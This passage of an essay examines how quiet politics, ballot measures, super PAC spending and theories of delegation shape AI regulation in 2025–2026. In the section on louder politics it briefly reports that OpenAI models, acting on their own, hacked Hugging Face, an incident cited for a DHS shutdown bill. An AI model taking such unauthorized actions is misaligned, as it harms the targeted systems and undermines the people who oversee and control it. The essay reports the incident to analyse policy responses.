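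Pressure continued after the law passed. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in applying it. That November, the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The Commission argued, correctly, that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. The proposal did not postpone the duties for developers of general-purpose models, which had begun to apply in August 2025.

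Lundgren and Tallberg found a strong preference for safety over innovation in Germany, so delaying the rules to help competitiveness was unlikely to be popular there. But officials had little to fear from voters over a detail like the timetable, since most voters were unaware of the rules themselves.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on September 29, 2026, after a month in which AI had received more attention than usual. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent auditor, and a committee of each board to review the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", and that companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.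 According to the accord, it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

Trump publicized the signing, discussing it with reporters outside the West Wing and posting the text online. Yet the industry still got the voluntary form that it would be expected to win in quiet politics. One reason is that the administration did not need persuading. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president spoke that day in favor of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Another reason may be the industry's structural power, since investment in data centers was supporting economic growth and the stock market.

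The details came later, with less publicity, when administration officials met the six companies on December 3 and announced dates. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes these controls as meant to stop models from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for them are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have a board committee meet by then, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

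The accord partly matches public opinion. People want someone to check the companies, but a majority wants that review to be required, and the accord is voluntary. Neither Congress nor the public had a formal say in its terms. The deadlines are still better than none, since journalists can ask in January which companies have hired an auditor.

### Why legislatures act without pressure from voters

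Several legislatures have passed binding rules for frontier AI without voters demanding them, which we would not expect under a simple version of quiet politics.

Politicians may be thinking about voters who are not yet paying attention. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued that legislators try to anticipate how inattentive citizens would react if an opponent or a journalist told them about a vote. V. O. Key called this potential reaction latent opinion. Anticipating it would also explain why mild laws pass so easily, since they protect legislators from blame and put little burden on the industry.

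Some legislators care about the issue themselves, which fits Matsusaka's findings. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, introduced SB 53 a few months after the veto of SB 1047, although there was no sign that voters were asking for it.

The industry is also divided. Culpepper observes that companies increasingly lobby individually instead of through associations, and that governments can play them off against one another. Anthropic's support for SB 53 made it harder for other companies to argue that the bill was unworkable. A company that already publishes a safety framework loses little from a law requiring one, and its rivals may lose more. Such divisions help pass rules that at least one major developer can accept, but are unlikely to produce rules that all of them oppose.

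### The costs of louder politics

If AI became a leading issue, legislatures would have more reason to resist the companies, but they might also write worse laws. In July 2026, members of both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm". Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the sponsors cited a recent incident in which OpenAI models, acting on their own, hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident was a good reason to consider such a power, but a rushed bill could give it to the wrong agency or define the systems so loosely that officials could shut down harmless ones.

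Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991 is often cited as a warning against rushed legislation. After a series of attacks, the House of Commons took the bill through all its stages in a single day. The Act banned particular types of dog, and critics have argued ever since that it should have focused on owners' behaviour.

Attention can also produce rules that reassure the public without changing much. In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), the political scientist Murray Edelman argued that inattentive citizens often receive symbols while organized groups receive material benefits. California's whistleblower provision comes close to being merely symbolic, if Winshell is right that most workers at an AI company would not qualify for it. A law that sounds complete may make further reform harder, since voters will stop asking about a problem once they believe the government has solved it.

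Culpepper worries about a noisy politics in which voters reject experts altogether and get their news from sources that no longer cover the same events. Salience restrains business only if people hear enough of the same facts to demand something specific. If people were angry at an AI company but had no shared account of what it did, the company could easily divide them.

Party conflict is probably the greater danger in the United States, where majorities of both parties still favor caution. Lax and Phillips found that state policy responds too strongly to party and ideology, so Democratic and Republican states differ more in their laws than in what their residents want. If AI became a partisan issue, some states could adopt stricter rules than most of their voters support, and others could adopt looser ones.

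## What did voters do when AI reached the ballot in 2026?

On November 3, 2026, Americans voted directly on data center measures in 41 local contests, and opponents of development won 40. Everywhere else, they could only choose between candidates, some of whom were backed by groups that had received AI industry money. Officials got fairly clear instructions about land, electricity and water from the local votes, but the winning candidates gained authority over AI policy with almost no guidance on how to use it.

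### Forty-one local contests

The best count comes from Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that favored them. In the one other contest, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a proposed limit.

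| What the measure would do | Contests | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centers | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
| Ban large data centers, or all with narrow exceptions | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
| Halt development for six months | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| Introduce zoning rules | 2 | Adams County, Ohio | Approved |
| Make certain large developments subject to a local vote | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin | Approved |
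| Demand financial guarantees from developers seeking certain tax breaks | 1 | Perry, Ohio | Approved |
| Express opposition, without legal force | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
| Express support, without legal force | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Rejected |
| Rezone land or allow data centers on it | 5 | Wilmington, Ohio (4); Boulder City, Nevada | Rejected |
| Uphold terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Ashville, Ohio | Rejected |
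| Require outside review and a hearing for large projects | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota | Rejected |

The score of 40 to 1 exaggerates how widespread the opposition is. Ohio held 21 of the contests, and four of those concerned a single proposed data center in Wilmington. More importantly, a community votes only if somebody puts a measure on the ballot, which is most likely where a project has already upset people. Petitioning takes work that a town content with its data center has no reason to do. Wilmington's opponents needed 1,122 valid signatures, equal to 35% of the votes cast there in the last election for governor, and they filed 1,529.

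Still, the opposition extends beyond towns that held a vote. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Opposition also crosses party lines. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor quoted by Mills, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions.

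The six local votes held earlier in the year went the same way. The first was in April in Port Washington, Wisconsin, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). There, 66% voted to require voter approval before the city creates large districts that use future property taxes to subsidize development.

Some residents who wanted a vote never got one, and a right to intervene is much weaker where officials can avoid the vote. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* reports that a judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that residents could not force a referendum on a data center's tax breaks. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed. The council in Mason, Michigan, repealed its data center ordinance instead of letting residents vote on it, and the mayor pointed out that the council could pass it again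 at its next meeting.

### Why Harwood and Clarksville voted differently

A proposal in Harwood, North Dakota, would have required an independent technical review and at least one public hearing before the city could approve large projects of any kind (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). Residents rejected it by 325 votes to 105. Newsweek and Fortune both said in headlines that Harwood had voted "in favor of data centers", but the vote was only on these review requirements.

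Harwood already had a data center on the way, since the council had rezoned 320 acres for the developer Applied Digital in September 2025. The proposal would not have affected that project, so residents who opposed the data center had little to gain from voting yes. Mayor Blake Hankey also argued that the reviews would cost too much for a city of Harwood's size and could affect other businesses.

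Supporters of the proposal offered another explanation, saying that a campaign against the measure had played a major role, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). One of them, Mike Swartz, said the speed of the original project had "blindsided" residents. Both explanations may be right, and neither implies that Harwood residents favor data centers.

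A second exception came on December 1, when voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, let the town issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). Construction had begun months earlier. The two measures covered only the financing and were not a direct vote on whether the data center would be built (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

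Opponents of development have won 46 of the year's 49 contests so far. Hollis, Maine, votes on a 180-day moratorium on December 8, and Mandan, North Dakota, votes on a ban a week later. Mandan's vote may be more informative because a developer has plans there but hasn't started building. If residents mainly resist projects they can still stop, Mandan should vote more like Ohio than like Harwood.

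### What these votes authorize

When residents vote to ban data centers, their city council knows how to respond to a developer's application. Few election results give officials such clear direction, but the ban covers only what happens on the city's land. None of the 41 measures dealt with how a company tests a frontier model, when it may release one, or who may stop it.

Many of the voters' reasons were local too. Trapnell lists worries about data centers' use of water, electricity and land, and about noise from their cooling systems. But some people were probably also voting against AI. Brent Buchanan, the Cygnal pollster, told Newsweek's panel that people in focus groups called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and that some wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Persily thought that wider anxiety about AI influenced how people saw the buildings.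 Ballots don't record which of these reasons mattered to a voter, so a council can't tell whether quieter fans and a cheaper power supply would change the result.

Local data center bans could affect frontier AI indirectly, since training a frontier model takes a lot of computing power. A company that one Ohio town turns away can build in another state, so a few bans will mostly move data centers around. If hundreds of towns refused, computing power would become scarcer and development might slow. That would be a crude way to control AI, because it would restrict careful and careless developers equally, and hospitals would have to compete for the same computers. The bans would also leave existing data centers running, including more than 200 in Ohio.

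### Statewide proposals

Ohio came closest to a statewide vote on data centers. A group called Ohio Residents for Responsible Development proposed a constitutional amendment to ban data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and needed 413,487 valid signatures by July 1. The amendment evidently didn't reach the ballot, since Ballotpedia's tally of 47 votes up to mid-November consists entirely of local contests, 41 on November 3 and six earlier.

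In California, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, merged their rival initiatives on AI and children in January 2026, but then took the proposal to the legislature instead of the ballot. The proposal dealt mainly with protecting children who use chatbots, so even a vote on it would have shown little about voters' views on dangerous capabilities in frontier models.

### The campaign groups and their money

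AI companies and their investors also tried to influence who would write the rules, mostly through super PACs. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) puts AI super PACs' spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. It uses data from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

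Of the two main networks, Leading the Future wants light AI rules and a single national standard, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim of such groups as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Public First's donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that none of the money went to elections. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and one that supports Republicans.

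Most of the money went into primaries. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million on them, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, was running for Congress in Manhattan. Sataua gives slightly higher figures: more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First in support of him.

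Bores's loss in June is a weaker warning to legislators considering AI regulation than it appears. Public First had outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one, so the result is poor evidence that the side with more AI money wins. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so Leading the Future removed an opponent without replacing him with an ally.

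The networks then became much more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, writes that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs "went undefeated in races they were always going to win". Leading the Future had raised around $100 million and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Sledge's interviewees thought the networks had pulled back because the industry realized how unpopular it was. That is plausible, although groups also like safe seats because wins there cost little and improve their record.

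### Advertisements that avoided the subject

Curi (2026) reports in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that the Public First and Leading the Future networks spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but that their television and digital ads "largely avoided" AI, the subject of their dispute. Curi doesn't give the number of ads that mentioned it.

Running ads about other issues was a sensible way to win votes if few people cared about AI, but it makes the results nearly useless as a guide to public opinion on AI. A voter who saw an ad about prices or immigration and then chose the candidate it praised expressed no view on AI. This strategy also keeps the disagreement over AI among donors and candidates, which fits the pattern of quiet politics.

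Smaller groups tried to make AI an issue. Guardrails Alliance, which favors stronger regulation, ran ads about candidates' positions on AI in Arizona, Montana, North Carolina and California. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, attacked Republicans' AI record in four states. In Kansas, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future paid for an ad that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit.

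### An AI effect or a Democratic victory

Most Republicans that AI groups supported in close races lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers helped Democrats win.

However, Republicans lost almost everywhere. *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Democrats took both houses of Congress and, by two days after the election, had gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures. *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* (Yglesias, 2026) estimates that Democrats did a little over four points better nationally than public information had suggested.

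Races where AI money and party favored different candidates can help separate the two explanations. The table draws on Sataua and on White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, and includes spending in primaries.

| Race | AI groups' spending | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), mostly or entirely from groups that favor light rules or data centers | Annie Andrews (D) |
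| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) from Alliance for a Better Future | Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) from Alliance for a Better Future | Troy Jackson (D) |
| Iowa, Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) from Alliance for a Better Future | Josh Turek (D) |
| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Adam Hamilton (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) from Public First | Ricketts (R), against an independent |
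| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) from Leading the Future; $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) from Public First | Moskowitz (D) |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) from Leading the Future | Sam Forstag (D); Flint conceded |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her from Guardrails Alliance | Don Davis (D) |
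| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) from Public First | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) from Public First | Shomari Figures (D) |

Party explains the results in the table much better than AI does. Democrats won all ten races in which they had a candidate, whichever side of the AI dispute had helped them. In Florida, the candidate backed by the network that wants light rules beat the one backed by the network that wants stronger safeguards. In Alabama, Public First's candidate also lost. If voters had been punishing candidates for industry support, these two results should have gone the other way.

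Cryptocurrency groups are a useful comparison because they lost heavily despite having no dispute with voters over data centers. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes how several of their prominent candidates lost on the same night. White counts $74.7 million from the crypto and AI industries on the losing side of competitive races. More than $64 million of that was crypto money in a single Ohio Senate race, so a headline about how badly "crypto and AI" money did is mostly about crypto.

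South Carolina is the strongest case for AI having affected a result. The AI industry spent more there than on any other competitive race in the general election (nearly $4.1 million according to White, whose figure is lower than Sataua's), and Andrews used the money against her opponent by calling her "Data Center Darline". Andrews won by 4.4 points, 51.1% to 46.7%. Each person who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so the issue would have had to switch at least 2.2% of voters to decide the race. That is more than the 1% nationally who told Cygnal that AI drove their vote, but a slogan repeated for months could have had a larger effect in one state. The slogan could also have been just a memorable insult in a year when Andrews would have won anyway.

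The evidence is better for local races. MPR News' *Data center backlash ousts incumbents in some Minnesota towns* (2026) reports that data centers were a factor in local races where proposals had caused controversy. Town officials decide on data centers themselves, and residents know whom to blame, so an effect on votes is more plausible there than in a Senate race.

A proper test would compare the swing in races with heavy advertising about AI against the swing in similar races without it. Even this comparison could mislead, because groups tend to advertise where they already expect their side to do well.

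### Authority without instructions

Even if a few candidates did lose their seats over AI, it would be hard to say what the voters wanted instead. Voters have to accept or reject each candidate's positions as a bundle, and the candidates also differ on prices, health care, the war with Iran and much else.

The problem is easy to see with numbers. Imagine that an observer thinks it equally likely that most voters agree or disagree with a candidate's AI policy. Because AI has little influence on votes, the candidate has a 51% chance of winning if most voters agree with it and a 49% chance if they don't. After the candidate wins, the probability that most voters agree is

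$$\frac{0.5\times 0.51}{0.5\times 0.51+0.5\times 0.49}=0.51$$

The victory raised it by one percentage point. If AI had dominated the campaign, and the two chances had been 80% and 20%, the same victory would have raised it to 80%. When AI has low salience, people still vote, but their votes provide little information about their views on AI.

Abdul El-Sayed, who won in Michigan, called AI the most important issue of the election and wants a cabinet-level agency to regulate it and a ban on superintelligence. His victory entitles him to vote for such a ban in the Senate, whatever voters' reasons for choosing him. But he can't credibly claim a mandate to pass one, because many of those voters would probably have supported any Democrat that year.

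Cygnal's survey gave slightly more guidance on policy. When asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. But a crackdown could mean higher taxes, liability for harm or compulsory testing, so the responses indicate at most a general direction for policy.

Ballot measures largely avoid the bundling problem. *Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives* (2008), by the economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate, argues that a separate vote on an issue can bring policy closer to what the majority wants when other issues decide candidates' elections. A state could ask its voters whether a developer must pass an outside test before releasing a frontier model. But only about half of the states let citizens propose laws or challenge them at the ballot, and the United States has no national referendum.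 Voters would also need to learn enough about testing to form an opinion.

### Candidates who moved before the vote

Still, voters can control politicians through elections without giving them precise instructions if candidates, like Arnold's legislators, anticipate what would lose them votes. If candidates change course before election day, they needn't learn anything from the result.

Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser to Democratic campaigns, observed that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Mamo took this as a sign of growing public resistance, though he admitted that he hadn't seen either governor's private polling. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so their results don't show whether the change helped. Voters may still have influenced both men if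 they feared losing support by not changing their positions.

The same fear may explain why the AI networks left AI out of their advertisements and spent so little on close races. On this view, the public restrained the industry even though few people voted on AI.

But the examples concern data centers, which affect neighbors and electricity bills. Opponents put up yard signs, and a governor can anticipate the opposition. Governors face much less public pressure over weak rules on testing frontier models, and neither Abbott's nor Shapiro's shift is evidence of movement on that issue. Mamo also warned against treating opposition to data centers as a national mandate, since some places want the investment.

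A shift made before an election can also be temporary. Abbott is leaving office, so Texans can't hold him to it. Shapiro has a new term, and when the next large developer asks the state for help, Pennsylvanians will find out whether the skepticism has lasted.

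## When may citizens leave important decisions to others?

Nobody can follow every decision a government makes, so citizens of any democracy leave most decisions to others. This is compatible with legitimacy if citizens keep enough control over whoever decides, but political theorists disagree about how much control that requires. Some think contested elections every few years are enough. Paul Tucker, a former central banker, sets many more conditions for unelected officials, and the philosopher Philip Pettit wants citizens to be able to challenge particular decisions between elections.

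### Representatives who use their own judgment

The members of Congress elected in November 2026 had almost no instructions from voters on AI. Edmund Burke would have accepted that. When Bristol elected him to Parliament in 1774, the city's other new member said that representatives should obey their constituents' instructions. Burke replied in *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* that a representative owes voters his judgment as well as his hard work, and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion".

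Burke thought that governing was a matter of reason more than of will. He argued that members of Parliament hear the arguments before they vote, while constituents who send binding instructions have decided before the discussion starts, perhaps 300 miles away from it. He still wanted members to give great weight to their constituents' wishes and to stay in close touch with them.

This is a good argument for leaving a subject to somebody else if you have no time to study it. But a representative may have poor judgment or serve himself, and voters who aren't watching won't find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, following the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, describes representation as making citizens' voices, opinions and perspectives present when government makes policy. If constituents never mention a subject, their representative has less to represent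 and can only guess at their interests.

Elections are the obvious safeguard, but Burke's career is mixed evidence that they work. He supported freer trade with Ireland, which Bristol's merchants saw as a threat, and by 1780 he was so unpopular in the city that he withdrew from the contest. An editor's note to Burke's speech suggests that he was right on the issues and his constituents were wrong. Whoever was right, his constituents were able to remove him because the merchants had been paying attention. But his patron, Lord Rockingham, then gave him a safe seat, and he stayed in Parliament until 1794.

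### Competition for office

The economist Joseph Schumpeter asked even less of voters. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, first published in 1942, Schumpeter (2006) defined democracy as a method of choosing who decides, in which politicians compete for votes and the winners get the power. He doubted that the public had a common will for a government to carry out. People who all want health, for example, may still disagree about vaccination. He therefore thought voters should choose a government and then leave it alone, and he disapproved even of bombarding representatives with letters. On this view, a public that ignores nearly every policy is doing nothing wrong, provided that rival politicians have to compete for its support.

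Piano (2018) points out that Schumpeter was at least as scornful of elites' abilities as he was of the public's, so his argument is not a case for trusting an educated elite. If both are poor judges, the reason for leaving decisions to politicians can't be their wisdom and has to be that someone else can replace them.

Competition alone doesn't guarantee that. Manin (1997), in *The Principles of Representative Government*, gives the example of the cardinals who elect a pope and have no control over him afterwards. Alexander Hamilton proposed in 1787 that American presidents should serve for life. Even if candidates had competed fiercely for such an office, voters would have lost all influence after the election. Schumpeter thought his definition implicitly included the power to dismiss a government, but he barely discussed repeated elections, which Manin considers the main source of voters'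 influence.

### Judging a government by its results

Voters can't force politicians to keep their promises, but they can vote them out of office. Manin argues that this gives voters influence over policy, because politicians who want to stay in office must predict, throughout their term, how voters will judge the results at the end of it.

Judging policies by their results requires much less of citizens than choosing policies in advance. Manin imagines a government that raises taxes during a slump to reduce its borrowing. Voters dislike the tax, but if the government's diagnosis is right, interest rates fall and firms invest and start hiring. By the next election, people can judge the policy by whether they have jobs, even if they never understood the theory behind it.

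Manin also cites work by the economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik on reforms that have no majority beforehand but gain one later. Suppose that 90 people in every 100 will gain $100 from a reform and the other 10 will lose $1,200, but nobody knows who the losers will be. Each person's expected result is

$$0.9\times 100-0.1\times 1200=-30$$

so everybody has a reason to oppose it. Once it is in force, 90% of people are better off and want to keep it. Manin uses such cases to show how a government can act against voters' wishes and still satisfy them later. But the losses in this example total $12,000 and the gains only $9,000, so a contented majority would be endorsing a reform that did more harm than good. The ten losers need some protection besides the next election.

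Voters can hold a government to account for its record only under certain conditions. Manin lists three: voters can tell who was responsible, they can remove those people, and the government has no great advantage in resources over its opponents. Coalition governments often fail the first condition because each party can blame the others. The results also have to appear before the election, so a decision whose effects take fifteen years will largely escape judgment. There is also some evidence that voters punish governments for droughts and floods, which suggests that they sometimes misjudge who caused what.

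The political theorist Jane Mansbridge uses the term "anticipatory representation" for legislators who try to please the voters of the next election instead of keeping promises to the voters of the last one. Like the legislators Arnold described, they may behave well even on subjects that nobody is following. Suppose that a vote has a probability *q* of becoming notorious before the election, and that notoriety would cost the legislator *L* points of support. Voting the wrong way for a gain of *g* points, perhaps through a donor's help, is then a bad bet whenever

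$$qL>g$$

If a decision has a one in ten chance of becoming notorious, and notoriety would lose the legislator five points, the donor's help must be worth more than half a point to outweigh the risk. But the loss, *L*, is close to zero for a legislator who is retiring or holds a safe seat, and the chance of notoriety, *q*, is close to zero if the decision is secret.

Politicians who anticipate voters' future opinions also have a reason to shape those opinions. They may explain a policy honestly or mislead people about it. Mansbridge therefore doubts that tighter electoral control is enough. She wants representatives and citizens to communicate and learn from each other between elections.

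### Small groups who watch for everyone else

Philip Converse found that many people answered survey questions almost at random, but that some had firm opinions on one or two subjects that mattered to them. He called these groups issue publics. Few voters follow farm subsidies, but farmers do, just as gun owners follow gun laws and retired people follow pensions. A public that seems uninterested in most issues may therefore still include some people who follow each one.

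Legislators rely on such groups too. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, compares two ways of supervising officials. In "police patrol" oversight, a legislature looks for wrongdoing itself. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and organizations the information and legal rights they need to complain. McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress sensibly preferred fire alarms, which take less effort and direct its attention to problems that people care about.

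The arrangement can be surprisingly reliable. If ten groups are watching an agency and each has a 20% chance of noticing a particular abuse, the chance that at least one of them notices is

$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 0.89$$

This assumes that the groups notice abuse independently. If all ten depend on the same agency report, and the report omits the abuse, none of them will notice it.

A more serious objection is that people who follow an issue closely are looking after their own interests. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups whose members each have a lot at stake usually organize more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. For example, farmers will notice a cut in their subsidies, but no comparable group of taxpayers will notice an increase. Issue publics protect everyone else only when they include people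 on different sides, or when someone has chosen to look after other people's interests, as a consumer organization might.

### How much say people want

Many citizens may like being left out. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse reported on focus groups and a 1998 survey of about 1,300 Americans. More than eight in ten respondents agreed that elected officials would help the country more if they stopped talking and took action. About three in ten agreed that government would run better if unelected, independent experts made the decisions.

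Hibbing and Theiss-Morse concluded that most people have little wish to take part in politics, and that when they demand more say, it is mainly because they fear that politicians are serving themselves. People want to know that they could step in, but they don't want to have to do so in an ordinary year. If that is right, much public inattention is a choice that people would reconsider if they thought someone was taking advantage of them.

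Michael Neblo and colleagues doubted the conclusions of *Stealth Democracy*. For *Who Wants to Deliberate—and Why?* (2010), they tested opposing statements, such as that officials should debate thoroughly before making major changes. Large majorities agreed with those too, so agreement bias had probably inflated the earlier figures. They also asked people whether they would like to discuss policy with their member of Congress, and invited some of them to real online sessions. Interest was much wider than *Stealth Democracy* suggested, and it was greatest among people less likely to take part in ordinary party politics.

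The two findings may be less opposed than they look. Someone who dislikes party politics could reasonably ignore it and still accept an invitation to an hour's discussion with a legislator. Neblo's results make it risky to assume that people who stay out of politics prefer to leave it to others, since many may only dislike the ways of taking part that they have been offered. Even if the public did prefer to be left alone, that preference would establish only perceived legitimacy, because people can be content with an arrangement that gives them no means of correcting it.

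### Tucker's conditions for unelected power

All these arguments depend partly on voters' power to dismiss whoever decides. Tucker worked at the Bank of England for more than thirty years, rising to deputy governor, and was troubled that nobody could vote him out. His essay for The Regulatory Review, *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, adds that courts can't make up for this. Judges can stop an agency from breaking the law, but an agency that stays within the law may still make choices that belong to elected politicians.

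The usual defense of agencies insulated from everyday politics is their expertise. Tucker (2019), in *Unelected Power*, thinks a society needs a better reason to insulate them. Experts could advise a minister in public and let the minister decide, as Tucker (2018) explained in a lecture on the book. Tucker's better reason is that elected politicians sometimes cannot make a believable promise, even when the public would benefit from one.

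Inflation is the standard example. In a simple version of a model that economists have used since the 1980s, a government wants low inflation (*π*) but can also create some jobs, temporarily, by letting inflation rise above the rate that people expect (*π*ᵉ). If *b* is how much it values that boost, it tries to minimize

$$C=\tfrac{1}{2}\pi^2-b\,(\pi-\pi^{e})$$

Whatever inflation people expect, the government does best by choosing *π* = *b*. People can work this out, so they expect inflation of *b* and set their prices and wages accordingly. Inflation then surprises no one and creates no extra jobs, so if *b* is 4, the country has 4% inflation without any gain in employment. A government that could bind itself to zero inflation would do better, but people don't believe its promise because it would always be tempted to break it. Handing the decision to officials whose reputations depend on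 low inflation is one way to make the promise credible.

Tucker needs further conditions because most of government has trouble keeping promises, and delegating on that ground alone would hand most of government to independent agencies. He would delegate a power only after wide public debate, and only if the power met all seven conditions in this table. The table's assessments of interest-rate policy draw on how central banks generally work.

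| Condition | Does setting interest rates meet it? |
|---|---|
| Legislators can specify the goal | Yes, usually as a rate of inflation, often 2% |
| The public's preferences are fairly stable and concern a serious social cost | Largely. Most people dislike high inflation, though they differ over how many jobs to risk in reducing it |
| Government has trouble committing itself to a settled policy | Yes |
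| The tools should work, and experts outside the agency can judge their use | Mostly. Many outside economists follow each decision |
| The agency won't make big choices about distribution or values, or shift political power | Doubtful. Higher rates help savers and hurt borrowers |
| The legislature can oversee the agency and, separately, whether the arrangement is working | Yes, if its committees are competent |
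| Society can give officials the esteem that will hold them to the goal | Probably. Central bankers are proud of low inflation |

### How a central bank measures up

Tucker also has rules for how an agency should work. Legislators should set an objective that outsiders can monitor, and rank the objectives if there are several. A committee whose members have equal votes should make the decisions. They should serve long, staggered terms, and no single politician should be able to appoint them all. The agency should publish the principles it will follow and enough information for legislators to judge it. It should not impose ruinous fines or restrict people's freedoms more than its purpose requires.

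The Bank of England has clear objectives. By law, it must first maintain price stability and, subject to that, support the government's economic policy. The government sets the inflation target, and nine committee members each have one vote on interest rates. But ministers largely control the appointments, and the outside members serve terms of only three years. The US Federal Reserve has stronger safeguards on appointments but less clear objectives. The president nominates its governors, the Senate must confirm them, and a full term lasts 14 years. Yet Congress has told the Fed to pursue both maximum employment and stable prices without saying which matters more.

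So neither bank passes completely, even at the task where the case for independence is strongest. The economist Larry Summers also disputed that case, telling Tucker in 2017 that central banks had gained independence to prevent high inflation, and that the argument lost its force when the main problem was too little inflation. Their work had also moved closer to matters that elected politicians normally decide, such as who gets credit.

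Tucker replied that elected politicians would have struggled to provide the stimulus the economy needed after 2008. Low interest rates were unpopular with savers, who tend to vote, and nobody would have trusted politicians not to inflate away the public debt. He also argued that unexpected inflation works like a tax on anyone who holds money, so a president or prime minister who controlled the currency could levy that tax without asking the legislature. This constitutional argument is the stronger of the two, since it doesn't depend on whether inflation is high or low. Summers's point about credit remains a problem. Tucker accepts some of it, and wants central banks to keep their asset purchases as small as their goals allow.

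Tucker is harder on bank supervision, which many central banks also carry out. Supervisors keep their findings about individual banks secret, so legislators can't tell how well they are doing until a bank fails. Their objectives are often vague, such as the "safety and soundness" of banks. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime and thinks it conflicts with democratic values. To fix it, he would have politicians approve a standard for how much stress the financial system must be able to withstand. The same officials can therefore hold one power legitimately even if the legitimacy of another is doubtful. Tucker does not always want less delegation, however. According to Money and Banking's *Making unelected power legitimate*, he also thinks some agencies responsible for financial resilience may have too little protection from politics.

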